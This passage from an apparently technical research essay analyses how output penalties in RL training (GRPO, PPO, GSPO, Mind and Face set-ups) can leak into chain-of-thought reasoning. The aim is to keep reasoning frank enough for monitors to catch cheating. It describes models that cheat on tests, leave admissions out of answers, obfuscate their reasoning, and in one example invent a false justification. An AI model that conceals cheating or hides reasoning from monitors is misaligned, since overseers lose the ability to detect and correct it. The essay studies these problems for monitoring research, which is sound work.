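The penalty can still affect the reasoning tokens through GRPO's division by the standard deviation. This happens if the developer subtracts the mean task reward from each task reward, as in the pseudocode, but then divides by the standard deviation of the total rewards. In the example with four responses, dividing by the standard deviation of the task rewards, 0.43, gives each successful CoT an advantage of 0.58. If the penalty for an admission were 10 points instead of 1, the standard deviation of the total rewards would be about 4.8. Dividing by that would give the same CoTs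 an advantage of only 0.05, so the reasoning would get almost no training on this prompt.

The shared divisor can also become too small. If all three successful responses admitted the edit and lost 1 point each, every total would be 0, and so would the standard deviation. Training code usually adds a tiny constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. If the constant is 0.0001, the successful CoTs get advantages of about 2,500 and the failed one gets about −7,500. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes both problems for ordinary GRPO with several rewards, where the reward with the largest scale can dominate the shared divisor and rewards that offset each other can shrink it towards zero.

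A shared divisor is always positive, so it can't make the update discourage a CoT that the task reward would encourage. It changes only how much each prompt counts. But if the developer subtracts the mean total reward from each task reward, the result includes the response's own penalty, with its sign reversed and divided by the number of responses, G. On average, the CoT then receives −1/G times the penalty's gradient. In the toy model with groups of four, this would be +0.0375, so training would make the CoTs slightly franker than the task reward alone would.

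To avoid both problems, the developer can centre and scale the two rewards separately. *GDPO* (2026) does this for training with several rewards, because scaling only their sum can erase differences. For instance, GRPO gives two responses the same pair of advantages whether their total rewards are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. GDPO normalizes each reward within the group and then adds the results, so a developer could give the CoT tokens only the normalized task reward. GDPO then rescales the sum over the whole batch so that its size doesn't grow with the number of rewards, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains. If the code applied that scale to the CoT tokens too, the penalty would affect them again.

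Separate scaling also changes the answers' advantages. In the four-response example, dividing the total reward by its standard deviation gives the first answer an advantage of −0.58, while scaling the two parts separately gives −0.42. An experiment that compares masked with unmasked training should therefore use the same scaling in both runs, or it will test two changes at once.

### A shared value network

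PPO uses an additional network, the value network, to forecast future reward. A token's advantage usually combines the reward the response eventually received with the changes in this forecast from one token to the next. A setting called λ, between 0 and 1, controls the mixture, and lower values rely more on the forecasts.

If the value network predicts the total reward, its prediction will drop as soon as a CoT starts to discuss the cheating, because penalized answers often follow such CoTs. The drop lowers the advantage of the tokens that caused it, even if the code doesn't apply the penalty itself to the CoT.

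In the toy model, an accurate forecast of the penalty reward is −0.5 before the CoT, −0.8 after a frank CoT and −0.2 after a silent one. With λ = 0, the frank CoT gets an advantage of −0.3 and the silent one +0.3. The gradient on the CoT logit is then −0.15, the same as without a mask. With λ = 1, the only forecast that enters a token's advantage is the one made before the model chose that token. This forecast acts as a baseline and doesn't change the average gradient, so the leak disappears.

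Long CoTs make this leak worse. When λ is between 0 and 1, the weight of the final reward in a token's advantage shrinks by a factor of λ for every token between that token and the reward. If λ is 0.95, the weight falls below 1% after 90 tokens. In a CoT of 3,000 tokens, nearly all of the training signal would then come from the forecasts, so masking only the reward would achieve very little. The solution is to forecast each reward separately, with two networks or one network with two outputs, and to use only the task forecast for the CoT.

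### One ratio for the whole response

Training code usually makes several updates from each batch of responses. After the first update, the current model differs slightly from the one that wrote the responses. To correct for this, GRPO computes an importance ratio for each token, which is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The ratio also determines which tokens GRPO clips.

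Alibaba's Qwen team found these per-token ratios too noisy for large models. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, replaced them with a single ratio for the whole response. This method is GSPO, and Alibaba used it to train the latest Qwen3 models of the time. The ratio is

$$s = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(c, o \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(c, o \mid x)}\right)^{1/(|c|+|o|)}$$

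where π_old is the model that wrote the response, and |c| and |o| are the numbers of CoT and answer tokens. GSPO clips whole responses, and it has only one advantage per response, so there is no room in it for split masking. GSPO remains in use for agents. *ACLArena* (2026), for example, adopted it for every stage of training a model on a sequence of tasks.

Zheng and colleagues also describe a variant, GSPO-token, that allows each token a different advantage. A developer could use it for split masking, but every token would still share the response's ratio and clipping. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) points out that a shared ratio obscures how much credit each token deserves. The shared ratio also lets the penalty affect the CoT.

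In their experiments, Zheng and colleagues clipped responses whose ratio fell below 0.9997 or rose above 1.0004. Suppose a response has 3,000 CoT tokens and 200 answer tokens, and earlier updates from the same batch have made its answer tokens 1% more likely on average while leaving the CoT tokens unchanged. The ratio is then about 1.0006, which exceeds the upper limit, so clipping cancels the update for every token with a positive advantage, including those in the CoT.

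In the four-response example, this would tend to happen first to the second response, because the penalty raises its answer's advantage from +0.25 to +0.75. The task reward would then stop training the CoT that led to a silent success, but could continue training the CoTs that led to an admission. This leak favours frank reasoning here, but the penalty still affects which CoTs the task reward trains.

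TS-GRPO avoids the problem by calculating a single ratio over the query tokens and separate ratios for the plan tokens. GRPO also avoids it, but has a smaller problem of the same kind. GRPO divides each response's sum by the length of the whole response, so a penalty that shortens answers slightly increases the weight of every CoT token. TS-GRPO instead divides each part's sum by that part's length.

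### Where the reasoning ends

To apply a mask, the training code must also identify which tokens are reasoning. Tags in the text mark the boundary, but the edge of a tag doesn't always fall between two tokens. Zhou and colleagues found that the closing bracket of the tag that opens the answer can end up in different tokens depending on what follows it, so they ended the reasoning just before that bracket. They decided against adding new tokens to mark the boundary because the base model would not have been trained on them.

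The marker that ends the reasoning should count as part of the CoT. If it counted as an answer token, the penalty would train the model's choice of when to stop reasoning. A model whose frank CoTs often led to penalized answers would become less likely to stop after a frank CoT, and might keep writing until the reasoning looked different.

The boundary between reasoning and answer is harder to draw in agent tasks, where the model may alternate between reasoning and tool calls many times. Tool calls count as answer tokens because they go to the environment, and tool results get no update because the model didn't write them. But models can reason outside the marked sections, for instance in a code comment or a note between two tool calls. A mask that relies on the tags would treat this reasoning as part of the answer and expose it to the penalty.

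Tokens are easier to label if every action has a fixed form. In *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), a model adds, drops and links pieces of evidence before it answers. The code assigns each reward to the tokens of the action that earned it, then compares that reward with those for actions of the same type in the group. A developer could record an output penalty the same way and apply it only to the answer tokens of the turn that incurred it.

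Without this restriction, the penalty can still influence the reasoning through the answer tokens, even when the mask works as intended. In the terminal task from the research note, the model wrote a CoT, an explanation and a command in each turn. If the penalties from every turn update the first turn's explanation, training will favour first explanations that make the later CoTs, and therefore the later explanations, less frank.

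Restricting each penalty to its own turn removes this incentive, but the model still writes later CoTs with the earlier explanations in its context. Once training has removed admissions of cheating from those explanations, the model may be less likely to mention the cheating in its next CoT, even if its weights would still produce the same CoT as before in the old context.

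## Why do shared weights let the reasoning change anyway?

A mask selects which tokens contribute to an update, but the update changes weights used to generate both the CoT and the answer. A step based only on answer tokens can therefore change the CoT too. Neither split masking nor full masking prevents this effect, called parametric spillover. Its size depends on how similarly the CoT and the answer use the shared weights.

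### What an answer update does to a CoT

Suppose the model writes a CoT c and an answer o, and the answer gets an output penalty R_pen(o), which is negative. Once split masking has deleted the penalty's term for the CoT tokens, the penalty changes the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, R_{\text{pen}}(o)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x, c)$$

where η is the step size. Now take any CoT c′ that the model could write for the same prompt. For a small step, the logarithm of its probability changes by approximately

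$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(c' \mid x) \approx \eta\, R_{\text{pen}}(o)\, \big\langle \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x, c),\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c' \mid x) \big\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for an inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. In a model with only three weights, the gradients might be (2, 1, 0) for the answer and (1, 0, 3) for the CoT. Their inner product is 2, which comes entirely from the first weight, the only one that affects both. With a penalty of −1 and a step size of 0.01, the log-probability of the CoT falls by 0.02, so the CoT becomes about 2% less likely even though no CoT token contributed to the step.

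If the inner product is zero, the step leaves the CoT's probability unchanged to first order, and if it is negative, the CoT becomes more likely. The spillover that remains after masking could therefore go in either direction. The deleted term would have multiplied the penalty by the inner product of c's gradient with itself, which can't be negative, so it could only have made the penalized response's own CoT less likely.

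An answer update can't make every CoT less likely, because their probabilities must add up to 1. The inner products average to zero when weighted by those probabilities. CoTs become less frank only if the frank ones tend to have positive inner products with answers that admit the cheating. This seems plausible, since a frank CoT and an admission describe the same thing in similar words, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

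### Spillover through the last layer

Researchers use the term learning dynamics for the study of how training on one example changes a model's predictions on another. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies this approach to over-refusal, in which models refuse harmless requests. More relevant here, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) examines how learning one response to a prompt changes the probability of a different response to the same prompt.

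*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) derives how a reinforcement learning update changes the model's next-token probabilities after any unfinished text. To first order, the change is a sum over all the tokens in the training responses. Each token's contribution depends on the reward of its response and on inner products between gradients at that token and at the unfinished text. Masking an output penalty removes the CoT tokens from the penalty's part of this sum, but the answer tokens remain. Their contributions can still change the model's reasoning, because the unfinished text can be a partial CoT.

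Tomihari splits these inner products into two components. One comes from the model's last layer, which computes the token scores from a feature vector, a list of numbers representing the text so far. The other comes from the earlier layers, which produce the feature vector. The last-layer component is larger when the feature vectors at the two places are more alike. As long as the inner product of these feature vectors is positive, this component favours a rewarded token over all others, whatever the context. By the same algebra, a penalized token loses the most.

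This is a mechanism by which training could lower a penalized word's score everywhere, which was Korbak's doubt about the word penalties. Suppose the feature vectors at a position in the answer and a position in the CoT are equally long and have a cosine similarity of 0.6, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles. When a penalty lowers the score for "detector" at the answer position, the last-layer component lowers it at the CoT position by 60% as much.

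A similarity of 0.6 is not unusual. Across different samples, Tomihari measured an average of 0.61 for the model Pythia-2.8B (minimum 0.25) and 0.66 for Qwen2.5-3B (minimum 0.04). But these are not similarities between reasoning and answers. Tomihari was trying to explain why reinforcement learning makes a model's outputs less varied, and applying the result to chains of thought is an inference.

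The last layer is a less convincing explanation when the penalty targets an idea, as the judge's did in the terminal task. Most words appear in both penalized and unpenalized answers, so their score changes should largely cancel out. Words typical of admissions, such as "verifier", would still lose some of their score in the CoT, but the model could say that it read the file in many other ways. To suppress the topic, training would probably have to change the feature vectors by changing the earlier layers. Tomihari argues that the earlier layers' component can reflect much finer similarities between samples. Changes to these layers could therefore limit the suppression to answers or spread it to everything the model writes.

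*Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, proves that influence between examples is symmetric to first order, because the inner product that measures it is the same in either order. If a step on an answer lowers a CoT's log-probability by some amount, a step of the same size on the CoT would lower the answer's log-probability by the same amount. The paper also cites Ren and Sutherland's finding that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. If this also holds between answers and CoTs, measuring the influence early in training would be informative about the rest of the run.

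Exact measurements take a lot of compute. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* considers only the first token of each response and uses an approximation to avoid running out of memory. A check that takes less compute would be to apply one masked update to a copy of the model and see how the probabilities of some saved CoTs change.

### A toy model with shared parameters

In the earlier toy model, the CoT and the answers had separate parameters, so masking protected the CoT completely. The penalty's gradient was −0.15 on the CoT logit and −0.08 on each of the two answer logits.

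Now suppose that one parameter, w, moves all three logits by the same amount. Its gradient is the sum of the three:

$$\frac{\partial J_{\text{pen}}}{\partial w} = \underbrace{-0.15}_{\text{CoT}} \; \underbrace{-\,0.08 - 0.08}_{\text{answers}} = -0.31$$

Split masking removes the first number, leaving a gradient of −0.16. A step along this gradient still lowers w, and w still controls the CoT, so the masked step reduces frank CoTs by about 52% as much as the unmasked step would.

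If the answer logits respond only a quarter as strongly to w, the answers contribute −0.04 instead of −0.16. The gradient is then −0.19 without the mask and −0.04 with it, so the masked step causes about 21% of the fall that the unmasked step causes.

These percentages compare single steps, which makes the mask look better than it is. With only one parameter, its value determines both how many CoTs are frank and how many answers mention the cheating, so a masked run goes through the same states as an unmasked run, but more slowly. In the version where all three logits move equally, frank CoTs fall from 50% to 29% by the time the share of answers mentioning the cheating falls from 50% to 25%, with or without the mask. In the version with the weaker response, frank CoTs fall to 18% by that point, because w acts mostly on the CoT. In either version, masking would not help a developer who keeps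 training until few answers mention the cheating.

Real models have billions of weights, and many of them may affect answers much more than CoTs. We can represent this by giving each logit its own parameter in addition to the shared w. A masked step then lowers the CoT logit by 0.16 times the step size, entirely through w. An unmasked step lowers it by 0.46 times the step size, with 0.31 through w and 0.15 through the CoT's own parameter. The masked step's reduction is 35% as large, but it also removes fewer mentions from the answers. For the same small reduction in mentions, the CoT logit falls 73% as far with the mask as without it. In this version the mask protects some of the CoT's frankness, though much less than a step-by-step comparison suggests.

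Small shifts can accumulate over thousands of steps. If frank and silent CoTs lead to passing answers equally often, the task reward won't restore the frank ones. GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model would limit the change. This penalty doesn't depend on the answer's score, so a developer could keep it on the CoT tokens even with full masking.

### How sharply the model separates reasoning from answers

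For most weights, the overlap depends on the layer's inputs. When a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, the inner product of the gradients at two positions is the similarity between the layer's inputs at those positions multiplied by the similarity between the error signals, which specify how the layer's output should change. If the inputs are very different in the CoT and in the answer, an update from the answer will hardly affect the CoT through that layer.

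If a model's layers clearly represent whether it has finished reasoning, it could learn not to mention cheating in its answers without changing its CoT much. Otherwise, it would learn not to mention cheating anywhere. This is why Korbak and another commenter on the research note expected less spillover in models larger than Qwen3-4B.

Tests of CoT controllability offer some indirect evidence. They measure how well a model can follow instructions about its own CoT. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and described it as the most capable model it had broadly deployed. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the model's results on CoT-Control, a suite of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a problem from an existing benchmark with one instruction, such as to avoid certain words related to the problem, to write only in lowercase letters, or to add a given word to every sentence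 of the CoT.

Longer CoTs are harder to control, so OpenAI compares models at similar lengths. Among CoTs of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. These figures cover only the question-answering tasks, but OpenAI found that results on those tasks correlated closely with results on the full suite. Astra's advantage held across all three question sets and all eight instruction types.

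The examples show how large the difference is. Each model had to solve a physics problem while alternating uppercase and lowercase letters in its CoT, without mentioning this rule. GPT-5.5 spent much of its CoT discussing the rule but reasoned normally, breaking it. Astra wrote out the whole calculation in alternating letters. Astra was also told to answer a trivia question while thinking about anything else. Its CoT described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near a window, and its answer was still correct.

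Low controllability may reflect a sharp separation between reasoning and answers. GPT-5.5 can presumably write an answer in lowercase when a user asks for it. If it can't do the same in its CoT, then some of what it learned about writing answers doesn't carry over to its reasoning, and a penalty on its answers might not carry over much either. If so, Astra's score is a warning sign. The instruction to avoid certain words is especially relevant because Qwen3-4B started avoiding a word in its CoT after lukemarks and colleagues penalized that word in its answers.

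The scores also allow nearly the opposite interpretation, because a model has to distinguish its CoT from its answer to follow an instruction that applies only to the CoT, and Astra does this well. Either way, the link between controllability and parametric spillover is an inference. CoT-Control measures whether a model can follow an instruction in its prompt, not what happens to the CoT when training penalizes the answer.

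The cause of Astra's high controllability is unclear. Its controllability increased during reinforcement learning, more than in earlier models. OpenAI is fairly confident that there was no significant pressure from directly grading the CoT, and quite confident that architecture changes don't explain the difference. This is compatible with spillover from rewards on the answer, but OpenAI doesn't claim that spillover is the cause. It found that controllability rose together with the model's ability to do tasks without written reasoning. That suggests a simpler explanation for cases like the trivia question, where the model can write anything in its CoT because it doesn't need written reasoning to answer.

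OpenAI's other tests fit this explanation. Astra doesn't seem able to hide reasoning that it needs to complete a task, for example by encoding it in unrelated text. The easily controlled part of a CoT may thus be mostly reasoning that the model can do without, which is also what training could remove most easily. Still, the expectation that parametric spillover will fade as models become more capable now looks less reliable than it did when the research note came out.

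### Using two models

A developer can make the inner product exactly zero by using different weights for the CoT and the answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, proposed a set-up of this kind called Mind and Face (originally Shoggoth/Face). One model, the Mind, writes the CoT and reaches a conclusion. A second model, the Face, reads the CoT and writes the answer.

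A comment on the research note describes how a company might do this. The Mind would be the company's flagship model and do all the lengthy reasoning. The company would train the Face to turn the Mind's conclusions into answers that people rate highly. A third model could summarize the CoT for users while leaving out private information or instructions for making weapons.

In their experiments, lukemarks and colleagues used a simplified version. They trained two models together with reinforcement learning, one writing the CoT and the other writing the answer. If θ_M stands for the Mind's weights and θ_F for the Face's, the updates follow the directions

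$$R(o)\,\nabla_{\theta_M} \log \pi_M(c \mid x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad R(o)\,\nabla_{\theta_F} \log \pi_F(o \mid x, c)$$

The Face's update doesn't change any of the Mind's weights, so there is no parametric spillover from the answer to the CoT. But the Mind is still trained on the whole reward, including the output penalty, so conditional spillover remains. The researchers therefore suggested combining Mind and Face with split masking.

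The toy model shows how the two measures relate to each other. The table gives the change in the CoT logit for a step size of 1, and a more negative number means frank CoTs decline faster.

| Tokens that the output penalty updates | One parameter shared by all three logits | Separate Mind and Face |
|---|---|---|
| CoT and answer | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| Answer only | −0.16 | 0 |

In this example, each measure alone removes about half of the effect, and combining them removes all of it. The split is nearly equal only because of the numbers in the toy model.

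The experimental evidence is limited. With Mind and Face on the ACRE puzzle, the penalized word "detector" sometimes stayed in the CoT, which it rarely did with a single model, but the results varied widely from run to run. The researchers took this as some evidence for the method. That seems fair, but a shared last layer should cause the most trouble when the penalty is on one word, so the benefit could be smaller for a penalty on an idea. Because the Mind was still trained on the penalty, these runs don't show how well the method would work combined with masking.

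Even with separate weights, the Mind could pick up the Face's habits if a developer later fine-tuned the Mind on complete responses, including answers the Face had written. In agent tasks, the Mind may also read the Face's earlier messages before it writes its next CoT, so those messages can influence its reasoning.

### What a second model costs

Mind and Face needs memory for two sets of weights and repeats some computation. As a language model reads or writes text, it stores intermediate results for every token in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token. The Face can't use the Mind's cache, because different weights produce different intermediate results. When the Face takes over, it has to process the prompt and the entire CoT itself.

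The researchers estimated that using two models takes at most twice the computation of using one, because a developer could always run both at every token and keep only the output of whichever one is supposed to be writing. They expected the actual increase to be smaller. In the terminal task with the judge penalty, runs with Mind and Face took 30% longer for the same number of episodes, using two models of equal size and unoptimized code. The increase may have been so far below 100% partly because a model can read existing text in parallel, which is much faster than writing it one token at a time.

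The researchers considered it reasonable to make the Face smaller than the Mind because its task is easier. Computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of weights, so a Face with a tenth of the Mind's weights would add about a tenth to the computation for a long response. The commenter who described the three-model version had expected companies to reject Mind and Face as too expensive, but was encouraged that some already show users a summary in place of the raw CoT. If a company already runs a separate model to write those summaries, adding a separate Face would be a smaller change.

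Another commenter proposed rewarding a strong model for helping a weaker model, whose weights stay fixed, do well on the task. The commenter first meant this to discourage flattery, then suggested that it might also reduce cheating, since the weak model could refuse to carry out a dishonest plan that it understood. But this arrangement would be a poor fit for an output penalty. Because the model that writes the answer can't learn, training could avoid the penalty only by changing what the strong model tells it. All of the pressure would then fall on the reasoning, which masking is meant to protect.

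### Separate vocabularies

A much less resource-intensive suggestion from the comments on the research note is to give the CoT and the answer separate vocabularies. The comment gives no details, but one way would be to replace each existing token with two, one for reasoning and one for answering. Each token has its own row of weights in the last layer, so penalizing the answer's version of "detector" would lower that token's score without changing the row for the CoT's version.

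Separate vocabularies would block the last-layer route that Tomihari's analysis describes, provided that the model chooses only among CoT tokens while reasoning and only among answer tokens while answering. The earlier layers would still be shared. If the developer created the new tokens by copying the old ones, the two versions of "detector" would start with identical last-layer rows, so a change in the feature vectors that made one less likely would initially do the same to the other. Separate vocabularies should therefore help most against penalties on particular words. A penalty on any admission of cheating could still change how the shared layers represent cheating, whichever set of tokens the model uses to write about it.

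## Why does it matter that the answer depends on the reasoning?

Suppose a developer uses split masking and has separate models write the CoT and the answer, as in Mind and Face. The output penalty then can't reinforce CoTs for leading to answers that avoid it, or change the CoT through shared weights. But the penalty can still affect the CoT indirectly, because it changes the answers, and the task reward trains the CoT based on how well the answers turn out after each kind of CoT.

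### Pressure that returns through the task reward

With split masking, the CoT's part of the update is, on average,

$$\sum_c Q_{\text{task}}(c)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(c \mid x), \qquad Q_{\text{task}}(c) = \sum_o \pi_\theta(o \mid x, c)\, R_{\text{task}}(o)$$

The penalty R_pen doesn't appear here, but it trains the answer probabilities π_θ(o | x, c), which determine Q_task. If this training makes answers fail more often after frank CoTs than after silent ones, the task reward will make frank CoTs rarer.

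In the earlier toy model, every response succeeded. Suppose instead that after penalty training, answers succeed 70% of the time following a frank CoT and 90% following a silent one. Half of the CoTs are frank, so the task reward's gradient on the CoT logit is 0.25 × (0.7 − 0.9) = −0.05, a third of the −0.15 that the unmasked penalty produced. Using separate models doesn't help, because the calculation involves only the success rates. The rates are invented, and the result comes from the formula, not an experiment.

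The terminal task from the research note suggests how such a gap could arise. A model that has learned to give an innocent explanation may then choose a command that fits the explanation, such as submitting an honest solution, which always fails in that task. The judge penalty lowered the pass rate, but we can't tell from the overall rate whether the extra failures followed frank CoTs.

The gap might shrink, because the task reward also trains the answers. In the toy model, if the success rate after each kind of CoT has its own logit, the task reward's gradient is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.105 on the logit for frank CoTs and 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045 on the logit for silent ones, so success after frank CoTs starts to catch up. If these two logits and the one that sets the share of frank CoTs all follow their gradients in small steps, the gap halves to 10 percentage points by the time frank CoTs have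 fallen from 50% to about 42%. It never closes, because the model writes more silent CoTs than frank ones, so answers after silent CoTs get more training. This calculation leaves out the penalty, which opened the gap and could keep it open.

The task reward can also favour frank reasoning. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) studied models acting as personal assistants that must decide which of a user's details to share. For eight reasoning models, they replaced the private details in each finished CoT with placeholders and then let the model answer. On average, the models shared about 8 percentage points fewer of the details that were appropriate to share, while their privacy score rose by about 3 points. So removing information from the CoT usually made the models worse at the task. If the toy model worked this way, with 90% success after frank CoTs and 70% after silent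 ones, the gradient would be +0.05 and the task reward would push the model towards frank CoTs.

DeepSeek-R1 was an exception and did 5 points better with the placeholders. In another test, Green and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B consistently took personal data from the prompt rather than from the reasoning. The researchers believe that the placeholders made the other models more cautious, so their performance may have dropped partly because of this caution rather than the missing information. Still, the sign of the pressure plausibly depends on whether the answer needs what the CoT contains. A model that has to plan a complicated edit to the tests would probably succeed more often if it wrote the plan down first.

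A developer can estimate the gap by sampling. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes VinePPO, which samples several continuations of an unfinished response and averages their rewards. If the continuations start from the end of the CoT, the average estimates Q_task. With one answer for each of 100 frank and 100 silent CoTs, the standard error of the difference between 70% and 90% would be about 5.5 percentage points, small enough to detect the gap. The CoTs should come from the same prompts, since a model may reason more frankly on harder tasks. Feeding saved text back into a model can also give different results from resuming the original generation, so the survey recommends measuring how much repeated runs vary.

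*Latent Thought Credit* (2026) uses a similar estimate to train models that reason partly in numerical vectors instead of text. It trains each thought using a score computed over several sampled answers, while each answer gets its own advantage. This makes a thought's credit less dependent on one lucky answer, but the credit still depends on how the current model answers. To avoid this, a developer could use a frozen copy of the model, saved before the penalty training, to write the answers that determine each CoT's task reward. The penalty then could not affect that reward through the answers. But the developer would have to sample extra answers, and the CoTs would be trained to work with an outdated answer model.

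A related problem appears in work on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its developer didn't want. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train each step of an agent only on its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. Later rewards therefore can't reinforce earlier steps that set up a hack. But they report that these hacks can return if the overseer's judgement depends on outcomes. Split masking has the same weakness, since the CoT's task reward depends on the outcome. MONA avoids it by having the overseer judge each step without seeing its consequences. Doing the same for a CoT would mean scoring the reasoning itself, which OpenAI advises against.

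### Rewards that cannot be split

Split masking also requires the developer to know how much of the reward came from doing the task and how much came from the answer's appearance. A reward model trained on people's preferences gives only one score, so if people prefer answers that are useful and that don't mention anything suspicious, the score will mix the two.

Here is an invented example in which the developer sees only the last column:

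| CoT | Usefulness of the answer | Effect of its appearance | Preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Silent | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

If half of the CoTs are frank, usefulness alone would give the CoT logit a gradient of 0.25 × (0.8 − 0.6) = +0.05. The whole score gives −0.025, so without a mask the model learns to reason less frankly and less usefully. Full masking makes the gradient 0, which removes the pressure against frankness but also the incentive to reason usefully. Multiplying the CoT's advantage by a number between 0 and 1 wouldn't help, because it would weaken both effects equally and leave the sign unchanged.

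The developer could train another model to predict the effect of appearance on the score and subtract its prediction. Any effect that model missed would remain in the supposed task reward and continue to train the CoT. Even when the two are distinct in theory, they may be difficult to separate. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish an agent's immediate reward from the overseer's approval, but note that the difference can be subtle in practice and that many ways of producing one also produce the other.

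Full masking keeps the answer's score from training the reasoning, which researchers who reward reasoning separately have also worried about. *SCOUT* (2026) trains models to answer spatial questions about images, with separate rewards for the tokens that describe the image and the tokens that reason about it. It includes the final answer's accuracy in both rewards, because otherwise the model might improve its intermediate steps while ignoring whether the answer is right.

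### Learning to write a clean answer after a frank CoT

In standard training, the average update is the gradient of the expected total reward, apart from changes such as clipping. This is no longer true with split masking, and the toy model can show that the masked update need not be the gradient of any function.

If an update is the gradient of some function, two cross-effects must be equal: how much a small change in the answer logit alters the gradient on the CoT logit, and how much a small change in the CoT logit alters the gradient on the answer logit. Split masking fixes the penalty's gradient on the CoT logit at 0, so the first cross-effect is 0. The second is −0.25 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.04 with the original numbers, because the penalty lowers the logit for mentions after a frank CoT more strongly when frank CoTs are more common. The two differ, so no function has the masked update as its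 gradient. Adding the task reward doesn't change this, because its own cross-effects are equal.

A small masked step can therefore lower the total reward. Suppose the model is equally likely to write a CoT that mentions its cheating and one that doesn't. After a CoT that mentions it, the answer succeeds 90% of the time and mentions the cheating 80% of the time. After one that doesn't, those rates are 80% and 20%. With a 1-point penalty for a mention in the answer, the average total rewards are 0.1 and 0.6. The true gradient on the logit for the first kind of CoT is −0.125, but the masked gradient is +0.025, so the masked update makes the lower-scoring CoTs more common. A developer who wants CoTs to keep mentioning cheating wants this change, but the total reward will suffer until the answers stop mentioning it.

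Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, examined a similar omission. Policy-gradient theory calls for discount factors, which give later rewards less weight, but implementations commonly leave one of them out. They proved that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function, and that on some tasks it drives the model towards the worst possible behaviour. Split masking won't necessarily do the same, but the usual arguments that policy-gradient training improves the total reward no longer apply. If one model writes the CoT and another writes the answer, each still follows the gradient of its own reward, but they could settle where neither can improve alone, even though changing both would raise the total.

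Giving up some reward can be deliberate. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) describes an agent that can reach its goal by a short path or a long one. A person is standing on the short path, and an agent that maximizes its reward pushes them into a river to get past. The proposed objective gives the agent no credit for what it gains by moving the person, so it takes the long path and gets a smaller reward. Split masking treats the CoT rather like the person's position. The model gets credit for improving its penalty score by changing its answers, but not by changing its CoT.

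In the original toy model, the mask slows training moderately. With a step size of 0.01, reducing mentions of the cheating from 50% to 10% of all answers takes about 2,400 steps without the mask and 3,200 with it, or about a third more, although masked training starts at only 36% of the unmasked speed. Unmasked training mostly makes frank CoTs rarer, while masked training has to teach the model not to mention the cheating in answers that follow them. By the end of the unmasked run, only about 10% of CoTs are frank, and 57% of the answers after them mention the cheating. By the end of the masked run, half of the CoTs are frank, and only 14% of the answers after them mention it.

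Many models can already mention a hint in their CoT and leave it out of their answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a supposedly leaked answer key. He then searched the 10,506 responses that followed the hint for keywords related to it. When the CoT mentioned the hint, the answer did too in 37% of cases, compared with only 4% when the CoT didn't. Penalising answers that mention the hint would therefore tend to favour CoTs that don't mention it, unless the CoT tokens were masked from the penalty's gradient. But even when the CoT mentioned the hint, 63% of answers already left it out.

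The models differed a lot in how often they carried mentions of the hint from the CoT into the answer. GPT-OSS-120B never mentioned it in its 819 answers, although 93% of its CoTs did, while Qwen3.5-27B carried most mentions over. These are correlations. The same features of a prompt may encourage mentions in both places, and keywords such as "pattern" and "source" can appear by chance. Most answers from the models that rarely carried mentions over were also just a letter, which makes it easy to leave out the hint. When the answer has to include an explanation, it is harder to leave out the hint without being misleading. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 recognized in its CoT that the evidence supported a different option, but in its answer it invented a medical mechanism to justify the hinted one. Split masking may train a model to do this if a task reward keeps favouring cheating while a penalty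 discourages admitting it.

Studies of privacy are less encouraging about how easily models leave things out. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) checked 4,000 responses from four models for sensitive conclusions that the models had pieced together from scattered information. The final answer leaked such a conclusion in 87% of cases when the reasoning did and in 57% when it did not. This 30-point gap is close to Young's 33, but only 13% of answers were clean after the reasoning had leaked. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026), the share of complete replies in which protected information appeared only in the reasoning ranged from 3% to 49%. How much a model must learn in order to write clean answers after frank CoTs thus depends heavily on the model and the task.

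### Whether the answer uses the reasoning at all

The output reward puts pressure on the chain of thought because the answer depends on it. Removing that dependence would remove the pressure, but it would also make the chain of thought much less useful to a monitor, so a developer needs to keep the dependence.

Training on outcomes might make the answer depend more on the reasoning. Wen, Liu and Zheng (2025) argue that rewarding correct answers implicitly encourages correct reasoning and discourages lucky guesses. This fits the gradient formula as long as correct reasoning leads to correct answers more often than incorrect reasoning does. If the model can find the answer without using its CoT, there is little reason to expect the reward to improve the CoT.

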